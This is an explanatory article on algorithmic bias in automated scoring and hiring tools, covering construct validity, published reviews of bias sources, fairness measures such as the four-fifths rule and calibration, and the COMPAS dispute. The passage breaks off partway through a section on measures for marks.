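# Algorithmic bias in automated assessment: sources, testing and correction

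## How an automated score is made and what counts as bias

An automated assessment system is software that turns information about a person into a score, grade, rank or recommendation. School systems use it to mark written exam answers, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to pick out patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Often the score is used as decision support, meaning that an official makes the decision and the score is one piece of information, though officials do not always treat it that way.

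Algorithmic bias usually refers to the ways these scores go wrong more for some groups of people than for others. *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a research review by Baker and Hawn, traces work on bias in educational testing back to the 1960s and notes that it anticipated much of the present debate. The problem came to the British public's attention in 2020, when the pandemic stopped pupils from sitting their exams and Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a formula to assign grades. The formula gave poorer grades to pupils at state-funded schools and better grades to pupils at smaller independent schools, even better than their teachers had predicted.

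### From an essay to a decision

A science exam might ask fourteen-year-olds to write a paragraph explaining why ice floats. The exam board wants to measure how well each pupil understands science. The quality it wants to measure is called the construct, and nobody can observe it directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary from the social sciences into computer science. They argue that developers always measure something observable and assume it is linked to the construct. Many of the harms that critics attribute to algorithms, in their view, come from a mismatch between the construct and what is actually measured.

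In automated scoring, the observable measure is a human reader's mark. In *Machines Imitating Humans*, Nesbitt and Quesen describe how a high-stakes testing programme produces these marks. Staff first score sample papers very carefully for every point on the scale. Other readers then train on the rubric, the written guide to what earns each point, and mark most of the papers. Two readers independently mark some of the papers, and the programme mixes in the carefully scored samples throughout to check the readers. The resulting marks are the target (or label), the recorded value that the developer trains the software to predict. The papers and marks together make up the training data. Most models need hundreds or thousands of marked papers, and the developer keeps some aside for testing.

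The developer converts each paragraph into numbers that a computer can process, called input features. In a simple engine, these might be counts of words, spelling mistakes and terms such as "density". In a newer one, a neural network produces hundreds of numbers that have no individual names. The model is the formula that turns features into a predicted mark. Training adjusts the formula until its predictions are as close as possible to the readers' marks. Once the model scores the papers kept aside as well as human readers do, it can work alongside them or replace them. Most programmes send a paper back to a person when the engine's confidence is low.

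Suppose one girl's paragraph scores 2 out of 4. The board has set a cut score of 3, so her result is "below standard", and her school uses it to put her in a remedial class. Whether she passes chemistry a year later may become data for the next model. The software computed only the score, while people chose the construct, wrote the rubric, hired the readers, picked the features and set the cut score. A different choice at any of those points could have put her in a different class.

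### Where the standard comes from

The exam engine reproduces the judgement of human readers, so the readers set its standard. Other models are trained on later outcomes, which become the standard instead. An employer, for example, might use records of which past recruits stayed for two years. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts, uses criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and signs of juvenile delinquency to produce a number from one to ten. Jacobs and Wallach report that its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Whether a defendant meets that definition depends on where police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on what the defendant did, but not on a judge's opinion of the defendant.

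A teacher can also grade with a general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, by pasting in the rubric and the essay and asking for a mark. Nobody has fitted the model to marked papers from this exam, so it has no target in the sense above. Its marks depend instead on the wording of the rubric and on whatever patterns the model learned in its general training. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines language models in this role, using Jacobs and Wallach's tests of whether a measurement is valid. Two of these tests are easily confused. Convergent validity concerns whether the scores correlate with other measurements of the same construct, and discriminant validity concerns whether they also vary with a different construct. A model whose marks closely track teachers' marks has high convergent validity, but may still have low discriminant validity if its marks for science also rise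 with the polish of the prose.

Plenty of consequential software involves no training. Ofqual's staff wrote their formula by hand, and people also specified the income check in Universal Credit, the British welfare benefit, by hand. The check added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case, reported by Human Rights Watch, in which a worker with a monthly wage of £1,000, paid on March 30 and again on April 29, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) separates software that applies an existing rule from software that also generates the rule, and gives résumé screening as an example of the second kind, though hiring uses both. An employer can give a reason for a rule of its own, such as a filter that rejects every applicant without a nursing licence, but a model trained on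 past hires applies a rule that nobody at the firm wrote and that perhaps nobody there can state.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Someone who calls a score biased may mean that it contains a systematic error, that it differs between groups, or that it puts some people at an unjust disadvantage. Writers on the subject often don't say which they mean. Baker and Hawn cite a survey of 146 papers on language technology that found this vagueness, and they repeat its advice to state what the system does, whom it harms, how, and why that counts as a harm.

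In statistics, bias means systematic error. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate it with height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error, and with a decent ruler the errors fall on both sides of zero, so the average of many measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles does not remove the overstatement. Similarly, training a model on ten times as many essays marked by the same readers will bring its scores closer to those readers' average mark, including any prejudice they share.

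A difference between groups can mean a score gap, where the groups' average scores differ, or a difference in accuracy. Baker and Hawn use "bias" in the second sense in their review, for a model that performs substantially better for one group than for another. An engine could give boys and girls the same average score even if its marks for girls were close to random.

To call a disadvantage unjust is to make a moral claim. In an early definition quoted by Baker and Hawn, Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote that biased computer systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate", where "unfairly" expresses the moral claim. Perrotta, in *Algorithmic bias and fairness in education*, likewise distinguishes between departure from a statistical norm and departure from an ethical one. A model can be biased in one sense and not the other. Baker and Hawn describe a model that forecasts students' grades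 and takes off five points for membership of a particular group. Including the group makes the forecasts more accurate overall, but a student in that group gets a lower forecast than a neighbour whose work is equally good, because others in her group did badly.

How easily bias can be shown in the 2020 grades depends heavily on which meaning of the word is used. The results clearly differed between types of school. Systematic error was much harder to establish, because the exams never took place and there were no true marks to compare with the formula's. The complaint that the grades were unjust did not depend on true marks.

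A worked case separates error from difference. Suppose the science exam carries 100 points and two schools take it. Northfield had a physics teacher all year and its pupils have mastered, on average, 70 points' worth of the syllabus. Southfield made do with substitutes and its pupils have mastered 60. An engine free of systematic error reports averages of 70 and 60. There is a ten-point score gap and no measurement bias. Now reverse the teaching, so that Southfield's pupils have mastered 70 points' worth and Northfield's 60, and add that Southfield's pupils are still learning English and that the engine takes ten points off their answers for grammar. Both schools average 60. The score gap has vanished, and the Southfield pupils have each lost ten points that they earned. In general,

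score gap = gap in the construct + gap in average error,

and the two terms on the right can cancel. Somebody who looked only at the averages would investigate the sound engine and pass the faulty one.

Professional bodies in testing have long insisted that a gap in average scores between groups does not by itself prove that a test is biased. *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), a statement by the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US association of testing specialists, answered a letter that had urged the University of California to stop using admissions tests. The letter treated racial gaps in scores as proof of bias, which NCME compared to blaming a thermometer for global warming. NCME quoted the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint rulebook of NCME and two other US associations, under which group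 differences should "trigger heightened scrutiny" but do not in themselves show that a test is unfair. That reasoning is sound, but a gap does not show that a test is fair either, and NCME goes on to state outright that unequal educational opportunities cause the gaps. That may well be right, but it is a causal claim about particular tests, and the statement offers no evidence that would rule out a contribution from the tests themselves.

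### What belongs in the score

Whether the grammar penalty at Southfield counts as an error depends on what the exam is meant to measure, which is called the construct. In a science exam, grammar is a construct-irrelevant factor because it affects the score but isn't part of the construct. The same deduction would be appropriate in an English exam.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test publisher Educational Testing Service (ETS), gave the idea its standard form in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He named two ways in which an assessment can fail its construct. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow and leaves out part of what it should cover. In construct-irrelevant variance, it is too broad, so scores also vary with things outside the construct. He thought that every assessment suffers from both to some degree. Irrelevant variance can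 push scores either way. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge make scores too low for poor readers and people with limited English. Scores come out too high for candidates who are helped by a clue in a question's format or who already know a comprehension passage. Messick regarded irrelevant difficulty as a major source of bias in scoring.

In its guidance on fairness review, ETS defines fairness as the extent to which the conclusions people draw from scores are valid for diverse groups of test takers. It says that whether irrelevant content is unfair depends on whether it affects everybody to about the same extent. An obscure font, for example, slows all readers with normal sight by a similar amount but slows a reader with poor sight much more.

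People also disagree in good faith about what a construct includes. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas. It looks irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics counted it as part of a broader construct called mathematical power. The construct also depends on the score's purpose, so reading skill belongs in a score that exists only to predict performance in a job that requires reading. A developer can therefore redefine the construct after the fact so that a bias no longer counts as one, and the only protection is to write the definition down before anyone sees the scores.

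Messick also distinguished between two kinds of adverse consequences. Some follow from an accurate description of real differences between groups, as in the first version of the Northfield and Southfield case, and he classed these as problems of social policy. Others follow from faulty measurement, which the test's makers should investigate. The distinction is useful but can become an excuse, because a board that reports Southfield's 60 accurately still decides, or lets a school decide, whether a low score leads to extra teaching or to being turned away.

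The 2014 *Standards* predate language models that can grade an essay on request, and a revision is under way. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI, machine learning and automation. NCME's *President's Message* of June 2026 said the revision was on track for public comment in early fall and announced a task force on validity and fairness in assessment that uses AI.

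### One rule against many readers

There is a serious case for replacing human readers with software, which applies the same rule every time. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains what is wrong with inconsistent judgement. Two people who are identical on every criterion can get different decisions because their files went to different reviewers, or to the same reviewer on different days. People also cannot plan their lives around a standard that shifts. Human readers are not a neutral baseline either. Nesbitt and Quesen, who favour careful machine scoring, write that people bring "a wealth of biases" to scoring, intentionally or not. Baker and Hawn give the example of school records of violence, where staff may document and punish an act by pupils of one race but ignore the same act by pupils of another.

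But consistency removes only one kind of arbitrariness. The chapter uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between decisions that vary without reason and decisions that follow a fixed rule for which there is no good reason. A coach who picks the track team by the colour of the runners' shoes every season is consistent, but has no good reason for the rule. Software prevents decisions from varying without reason, but it can still apply a baseless rule to everyone.

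If four out of twenty readers take a point off any answer that contains features of African American English, a pupil who writes that way has a one-in-five chance of losing the point at each exam. A model trained on all twenty readers' marks in the usual way, by minimising squared error, will instead take a fifth of a point off every such answer if its input features carry traces of dialect. The total loss is the same, but if the exam board rounds to whole marks, the loss falls on answers that would otherwise score just above a rounding point. Marking them again with the same engine gives the same result. Similarly, when several employers buy the same screening product, an applicant whom it assesses wrongly will get the same wrong result from each of them.

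A single rule does have the advantage that an investigator can test it. She can submit the same essay a thousand times, changing one phrase each time, and see how the score changes. A panel of human readers would not agree to read the essay that many times, and they would remember it from earlier readings.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also object to the comparison itself, because consequential decisions about hiring, credit or admission rarely rest on one person's private judgement. Organisations know that individuals are fallible, so they use written criteria, reasons and appeals, and automation can remove those protections. Their example is a system that determined whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person, because that person was an amputee. A human official would have understood this from a note, but the form had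 no place for one.

A fair comparison of automated and human scoring tests each whole procedure, including its checks and routes of appeal, on the same cases and against a standard that neither produced. Such a standard is hard to find when the engine was trained on human marks. Nesbitt and Quesen recommend comparing the engine's scores with human scores separately for each group of students, but they concede that this check falls short if the human scorers were biased. The check would pass an engine that reproduced their bias exactly, and would show disagreement if the engine had avoided it.

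## What published reviews say about where bias enters

Before testing a scoring system, an assessor has to decide what to look for. The science exam engine may use hundreds of unnamed numbers, and the pupils differ by sex, race, first language, disability, school and much else. She can't check every combination, and if she checks enough of them, a few will show differences by chance. Review articles are a sensible place to start because they collect faults that other people have found or suspected. She can turn each fault into a specific suspicion about her own system and write down, before seeing any scores, what would confirm it.

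### One framework behind most of the lists

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, sorted the sources of harm into six types. They objected to blaming harm to particular groups on "biased data" because they thought the phrase covered too many different problems to help anyone solve them. Baker and Hawn used the six types in their review of education. Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, studied software that screens résumés and scores job interviews. They divided the work into four stages (generating the training data, training the model, testing it and deploying it) and named seven sources of bias, which they credited partly to Suresh and Guttag. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026), in *Bias in AI systems*, used four broader families.

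The table shows how these schemes correspond to the steps that produce a score. A dash means the scheme has no separate name for the fault.

| Step | What can go wrong | Suresh and Guttag | Hickman and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past events produce the records | The records are accurate but reflect unequal chances | Historical | Historical | Historical or representational |
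| The developer gathers cases | One group has too few cases | Representation | Representation | Selection or measurement |
| People record the target and inputs | The record is a poor stand-in for the construct, or raters respond to something irrelevant | Measurement | Measurement; human | Selection or measurement |
| The developer fits the model | One formula covers groups that need different ones | Aggregation | Aggregation | – |
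| The developer fits the model | The model widens the gap between groups | Learning (added by 2021) | Learning | Algorithmic or optimisation |
| The developer tests the model | The test cases differ from the people whom the system will score | Evaluation | – | – |
| An organisation uses the score | The purpose or setting is not the one the developer planned for | Deployment | – | – |
| Use continues | People or conditions change | – | Emergent | – |
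| Use continues | The scores affect the data for the next model | – | – | Feedback or emergent |

For the exam engine, the assessor might write that few training papers came from schools with many English learners, so the engine may mark those pupils less accurately. She might add that some readers took points off for dialect, so the engine probably does too, and that the developer tested it only on last year's questions. She can check some of these entries in the developer's records without running the engine.

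Reviews should distinguish the points where bias enters because different faults can have the same effect on scores. Southfield's ten lost points might come from readers who penalised grammar, or from a shortage of papers by pupils still learning English. Collecting more papers marked by the same readers would help only with the shortage.

Baker and Hawn give examples of most of the types of bias. A model that predicted graduation at one university had data on more than 14,000 students, of whom 44 were indigenous, and its performance for those 44 was very unstable. This representation bias arose even though the university had included all its undergraduates. In their example of deployment bias, a teacher assigns participation grades using software designed to identify disengaged pupils so that someone can help them.

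Learning bias can widen the gap in pass rates between groups even when a model gets every group's average right. Suppose that human marks follow a bell curve in each of two groups, with averages of 55 and 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A model reproduces both averages, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 7 in each group. With a cut score of 60, 31% of the higher-scoring group and 16% of the other pass under human marking, compared with 24% and 8% under the model. The lower-scoring group's pass rate falls from about half the other group's to about a third. This is one form of bias amplification, in which a system's predictions show a larger gap between groups than its training data did.

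A fault can appear in the table without being common. The evidence on aggregation bias, for example, is mixed. Baker and Hawn describe software for detecting boredom, frustration and similar states in pupils. It worked less well for urban, suburban and rural pupils alike when the developers trained it on all three groups together than when they trained it on each separately. But Baker and Hawn also describe an essay-scoring experiment with writers from six countries, in which using a separate model for each country increased the bias. On representation bias, Hickman and colleagues write that a shortage of cases from one group does no harm if the inputs predict the outcome in the same way for everybody. Occupational psychologists long believed that this was usually true in hiring, but researchers have recently disputed it. An assessor who finds a shortage therefore still has to test whether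 it does harm.

### One word for several faults

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, show that researchers use the word "bias" for very different things. They used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles into topics by their vocabulary, kept 18 topics, and read the most typical articles in each. Much of this research has nothing to do with unfair treatment. In a neural network, a bias is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. In magnetic resonance imaging, it is a smooth distortion that degrades the image. Designers of search algorithms add bias on purpose to reach a good solution sooner. An assessor who searches a database for "bias" will find articles using all of these meanings.

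Their own classification is untidy too. They put the search algorithms under "data bias", which seems wrong because the preference comes from the algorithm. Their summary of the standard types of bias cites the 2021 version of Suresh and Guttag's framework but lists only the six from the original version, omitting learning bias.

Writers on assessment sometimes use the same terms differently, in ways that are easy to miss. Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, in *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs*, use "score bias" for a language model's tendency to mark essays too high or too low overall. An engine that took half a point off every essay would have a score bias in this sense, even though it treated all groups alike. Baker and Hawn use "representation" for how many cases a group has in the data. Ahmad and colleagues use "representational" for unequal power relations reflected in collections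 of text and images, and they class missing groups under selection. Hickman and colleagues call bias "emergent" when the link between inputs and outcomes has shifted since launch, for instance because some applicants now write their answers with a chatbot. Ahmad and colleagues use the same word when a model's outputs have begun to influence its future inputs.

Ahmad and colleagues also define bias so broadly that the word loses much of its use. They call a system biased if it shows any disparity on at least one widely accepted fairness test. Baker and Hawn cite proofs that a system cannot pass several such tests at once unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal rates of the outcome. Almost every real system is therefore biased by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, and an assessor learns nothing from hearing that hers is. She would do better to copy the description of a fault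 into her list without its label.

### What the counted studies found

Baker and Hawn tabulate 21 studies of particular educational systems and conclude that models trained on one group of learners tend to do worse on another, with exceptions. In an early study, E-Rater, the essay-scoring engine made by ETS, gave Hispanic and Asian American 11th-graders higher scores than human readers did. Later studies tested a newer version on essays for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. They did not find that pattern, but on some types of essay the engine gave African American candidates substantially lower scores than the readers did. Both versions gave Chinese candidates higher scores than human readers did. Several models that forecast course results or graduation did worse for male students, while several that predicted who would drop out of online courses did worse for female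 students. An assessor can use these findings to choose which groups to compare, but not to predict the direction of the difference, and should repeat the comparison whenever the vendor updates the engine.

Hickman and colleagues narrowed 3,321 records on hiring to 328 articles. They searched for definitions of fairness and methods of correction, and took their seven sources of bias from earlier frameworks, so 328 is not the number of studies supporting that list. They do cite evidence for particular sources, such as findings that the transcription software used in scoring interviews is less accurate for Black speakers and people with accents. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) is a 55-page multidisciplinary survey.

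Research on language models as graders is newer than the studies in Baker and Hawn's tables. Favero and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of language models grading argumentative essays, and 40 of the studies used an OpenAI GPT model. Twelve studies found that the model marked too generously and thirteen that it marked too harshly, including one that found both. Thirteen of the 46 found that models avoid the highest and lowest scores. This narrowing of scores is the learning bias in the worked example if group averages stay the same, but it may not be if the averages also move closer together.

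Two findings are more useful to an assessor. Marks followed surface features of the language in five studies, and the model's performance varied with the writer's command of English in eight. Both point to a construct problem that Favero and colleagues also find in the essay collections. On average, 56% of the separate qualities that markers score in a collection concern rhetorical effectiveness, mostly clear language and organisation, and very few concern the logic of the argument. A pupil who reasons well but writes awkward English has little chance to show that reasoning on such a scale.

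### How far to trust the reviews

Selection methods differ considerably across the reviews. Baker and Hawn wrote a narrative review, so readers cannot check its coverage as they could if it reported a search with record counts. Ahmad and colleagues say they first collected their 72 references as readings for an undergraduate course and make no claim to systematic coverage. An assessor can take ideas from their tutorial but cannot use it to estimate how often anything it describes happens. Favero and colleagues registered their plan in advance and report each stage of screening, but their numbers do not add up. They started with 3,467 records and removed 592 duplicates, leaving 2,875, yet they report excluding 2,999 on reading the abstracts. This looks like a reporting slip, and it doesn't by itself discredit their account of the 46 studies.

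The reviews' totals should not be added together. *Evaluating the Landscape of Automated Scoring with GenAI* (Li, Kurimchak and colleagues, 2026) covers 107 studies of automated scoring published since January 2023. The 46 studies in Favero and colleagues' review all date from 2023 to 2025, so some may well be among the 107. The 46 are also not independent of one another. Fourteen used versions of a single collection of American school essays, first released in 2012, and several come from the same research teams. Those essays may also have been in the language models' training data, which would inflate the models' results.

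A few famous cases also recur across the reviews. Baker and Hawn, Hickman and colleagues, and Ahmad and colleagues all cite COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants. Baker and Hawn and Ahmad and colleagues both cite a study of software that picked patients for extra care and underestimated the needs of Black patients. Hickman and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues both cite a test in which commercial speech recognition made about twice as many word errors for Black speakers. These cases are good examples of how a fault works, but they don't show how likely an ordinary essay engine is to have the same fault. Writers choose them because they are striking, and citing the same case in several reviews doesn't add evidence.

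The agreement among the schemes also calls for caution. Baker and Hawn, Hickman and colleagues, and Jarrahi and colleagues all recognise historical, representation, measurement and aggregation bias, but they all took these types from Suresh and Guttag rather than identifying them independently. They found the framework convenient, which counts somewhat in its favour.

### What the reviewers found missing

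The clearest gap is in testing. In preliminary figures from Li and colleagues, 55% of 107 studies acknowledge fairness, but only 12 (11.2%) test it. Researchers more often report overall agreement with human marks, usually through quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Favero and colleagues reviewed 46 studies, of which 24 used this statistic and 14 of those found agreement above 0.60, conventionally considered substantial. But a scoring engine can reach that level while scoring a small group too low, because the group's papers barely affect the overall result. Only four of the 46 studies compared demographic groups. Three looked at gender, one of them also at age, and found no difference. The only one to report on the writers' linguistic background found that it mattered.

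Researchers have paid little or no attention to most groups. Baker and Hawn found no study of algorithmic bias in education that looked at transgender or non-binary learners, religious minorities, the children of migrant workers or speakers of different dialects, and only one that included indigenous learners. Nearly all the studies they found had authors working in the United States. Researchers also tend to use very broad categories, treating all Asian Americans, or everyone from China, as one group. Missing data is part of the reason. Favero and colleagues found the writers' first language missing or incomplete in 11 of 29 essay collections, and researchers can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Small samples are another obstacle, because dividing pupils into narrower groups leaves fewer in each.

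Baker and Hawn suggest deciding which groups belong on the list by asking whether a teacher or designer could change the characteristic that defines them. A pupil's first language and her parents' education qualify because nobody can change them, but a habit of guessing to trick the software does not. This is a reasonable rule for schools, though the assessor should also add any group whose members have already complained.

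Researchers know least about whether corrections work in practice. Hickman and colleagues counted 264 mentions of methods that alter the training data, 256 of methods that alter the training itself and 92 of methods that alter the finished scores, but a mention doesn't mean the method was tested on real applicants. Some of the most studied methods need each applicant's group as an input during scoring, which Hickman and colleagues consider illegal for hiring in the United States and Europe. They also report that researchers know little about combining methods, and they call for research on when combinations succeed in high-stakes settings. A vendor who answers an assessor's list by naming a published method has therefore not shown that the method worked on the vendor's own system.

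## Choosing how to measure bias

An assessor with a list of suspected faults still needs a numerical measure to test for each one. Researchers have proposed several, and a system can pass one and fail another on the same data. She should therefore choose her measure before she sees any scores. A hypothetical hiring test shows how the common measures work and where their results differ.

Two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each take the test. In group A, 50% are qualified for the job, and in group B, 30% are. Assume for now that we know this for certain. The test passes 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups.

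| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified, failed | 100 | 60 |
| Unqualified, passed | 100 | 140 |
| Unqualified, failed | 400 | 560 |
| All passes | 500 | 380 |

The selection-rate ratio is a group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. For group B, it is 38% / 50% = 0.76.

The two error rates take account of who was qualified:

false positive rate (FPR) = unqualified people passed / all unqualified people

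false negative rate (FNR) = qualified people failed / all qualified people

Both rates are 20% in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this equality error rate balance.

Positive predictive value (PPV) starts from the people who passed:

PPV = qualified people passed / all people passed

The test's positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that are correct, is 400/500, or 80%, for group A and 240/380, or 63%, for group B. The test lacks predictive parity, which requires these values to be equal.

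So the test looks even-handed if we compare error rates, but seems to disadvantage group B if we compare pass rates. Comparing predictive value could suggest that it favours group B, since a larger share of that group's passes went to people who can't do the job.

### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted by the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law (EEOC, 1978), made the selection-rate ratio prominent. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact" on a race, sex or ethnic group. Group B's ratio of 0.76 is below that threshold, though 20 more passes would raise it to exactly 0.80.

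The guidelines allow exceptions to the threshold. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference might not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. Even when the ratio is low, the employer can keep the test by validating it, which means producing evidence that it predicts or represents performance in the job. If two tests are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

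The ratio is a seriously flawed measure of error because an employer can improve it by buying a worse test. A perfect test would pass 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, for a ratio of 0.60, while a coin toss would pass about 500 from each, for a ratio of about 1. Its important advantage is that it can be calculated without deciding who was really qualified.

The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. In an opinion of 9 June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a group, whether or not anyone intended it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations.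 The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines themselves and has sent its proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's timetable called for a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. But as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses, Title VII itself has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce its disparate-impact provisions, so an employer that stopped calculating the ratio would be taking a risk.

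### Why error rates and predictive values conflict

The invented test has equal error rates but unequal predictive values, and adjusting the cut score will not make both equal. Chouldechova showed why algebraically.

Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, known as the base rate. Out of N people, the test passes N × p × (1 − FNR) who are qualified and N × (1 − p) × FPR who are not. Dividing the unqualified passes by the qualified ones gives (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. So

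(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR))

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.429 × 0.583 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group B, and both values match the table.

Suppose the employer wants 80% of the group B applicants who pass to be qualified, as in group A, while still failing only 20% of qualified applicants. The formula gives group B a false positive rate of 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 8.6%. In group B, 240 qualified and 60 unqualified applicants then pass. An unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to pass as one from group B, and the selection-rate ratio drops to 0.60.

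Requiring equal pass rates can also mean passing unqualified people. Group B contains only 300 qualified people, so if 500 of its members pass, at least 200 of them are unqualified, however good the test is.

The one exception in the algebra is a test that never passes an unqualified person. Such a test has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, whatever the base rates, but few real tests come close to this.

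### Scores that state a probability

Many systems report a probability or a risk level and leave the cut to somebody else. The usual requirement for these is calibration. Among people to whom the system gives a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% should turn out to be qualified, and this should hold within each group. Chouldechova uses a slightly looser definition, under which a given score must mean the same thing in both groups:

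P(qualified | score = s, group A) = P(qualified | score = s, group B), for every score s.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. If the cutoff is 60%, and most candidates who pass score around 90% in group A but around 65% in group B, the two groups' predictive values will differ even though every score is accurate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, combined calibration within groups with two further conditions. The average score of qualified people should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of unqualified people. These two conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. They proved that a scoring method, whether software or a panel of human judges, can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even a method that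 nearly satisfies all three must be close to one of these exceptions.

A few lines of algebra are enough to see why. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people, and suppose that both are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y).

If p differs between the two groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means prediction is perfect.

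The hiring test illustrates the conflict. If each applicant's score is a calibrated probability of being qualified, a pass gives a score of 80% in group A and 63% in group B, and a fail gives 20% in group A and 10% in group B. Qualified applicants then score 68% on average in group A, but only 52% in group B.

### The dispute over COMPAS

These results came out of a public argument about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. A "positive" here is a label of medium or high risk, which is bad for the defendant. A false positive is a defendant who received that label but was not arrested for a new offence within two years. The figures below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

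| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the risk-assessment tool COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labeled higher risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated by race.

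Both sides had calculated their figures correctly. Chouldechova reanalysed the data and found the scores approximately calibrated, with predictive parity at the cut ProPublica had used and at every higher one. The error rates were unequal across the range of cuts, including the stricter cut that some critics preferred. The counts also satisfy the formula, which gives a false positive rate of 1.06 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.23 for white defendants.

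Most of the gap in false positive rates follows from the difference in arrest rates, if a label must be equally accurate for both groups. If Northpointe's tool had had the same PPV and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the formula would put the false positive rate at 27% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Northpointe could have dropped the requirement of equal accuracy, but whether it should have is a moral question on which the algebra has no bearing.

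Both sides have a real case. In a reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that a test that looks good to its customers, mainly judges, looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies. Chouldechova quantified the harm under a simple policy in which a high-risk label brings a longer penalty. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average penalty is longer for Black defendants than for white defendants by the added time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the label added a year in custody, the gap would be about 11 weeks on the Broward figures. In defence of calibration, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without it the same score means different things for different groups. A judge who knows this has a reason to treat the groups differently.

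COMPAS was also miscalibrated by sex, which got much less attention. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. A judge who assumed the rating meant the same for both sexes would overestimate a woman's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Measures for marks

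Most graded work receives a mark rather than a pass or fail, and counting only passes discards information. Suppose the hiring test is an essay that human readers mark out of 100, and a mark of 60 or above counts as qualified. Their marks average 60 in group A and 55 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If the marks follow a bell curve, 50% of group A and 31% of group B are qualified, close to the figures in the original table. A scoring engine marks the same essays, and its marks average 60 for group A and 53 for group B.

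The standardized mean difference compares the engine with the readers inside one group:

standardized mean difference = (engine's average − readers' average) / standard deviation of the readers' marks

The standardized mean difference between the engine's marks and the readers' marks is 0 for group A and −0.20 for group B. A common rule of thumb in essay scoring is to investigate any difference larger than 0.15 in either direction, so group B's result would need investigating. Researchers also use the same name for the gap between two groups' mean marks divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the readers' marks and 0.7 for the engine's. The 0.15 limit does not apply to this second measure, because an engine that agreed with the readers on every essay would also have a gap of 0.5 and would fail.

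An average shortfall of two points could mean two points off every essay or four points off half of them. The conditional score gap separates these cases by comparing people of equal standing:

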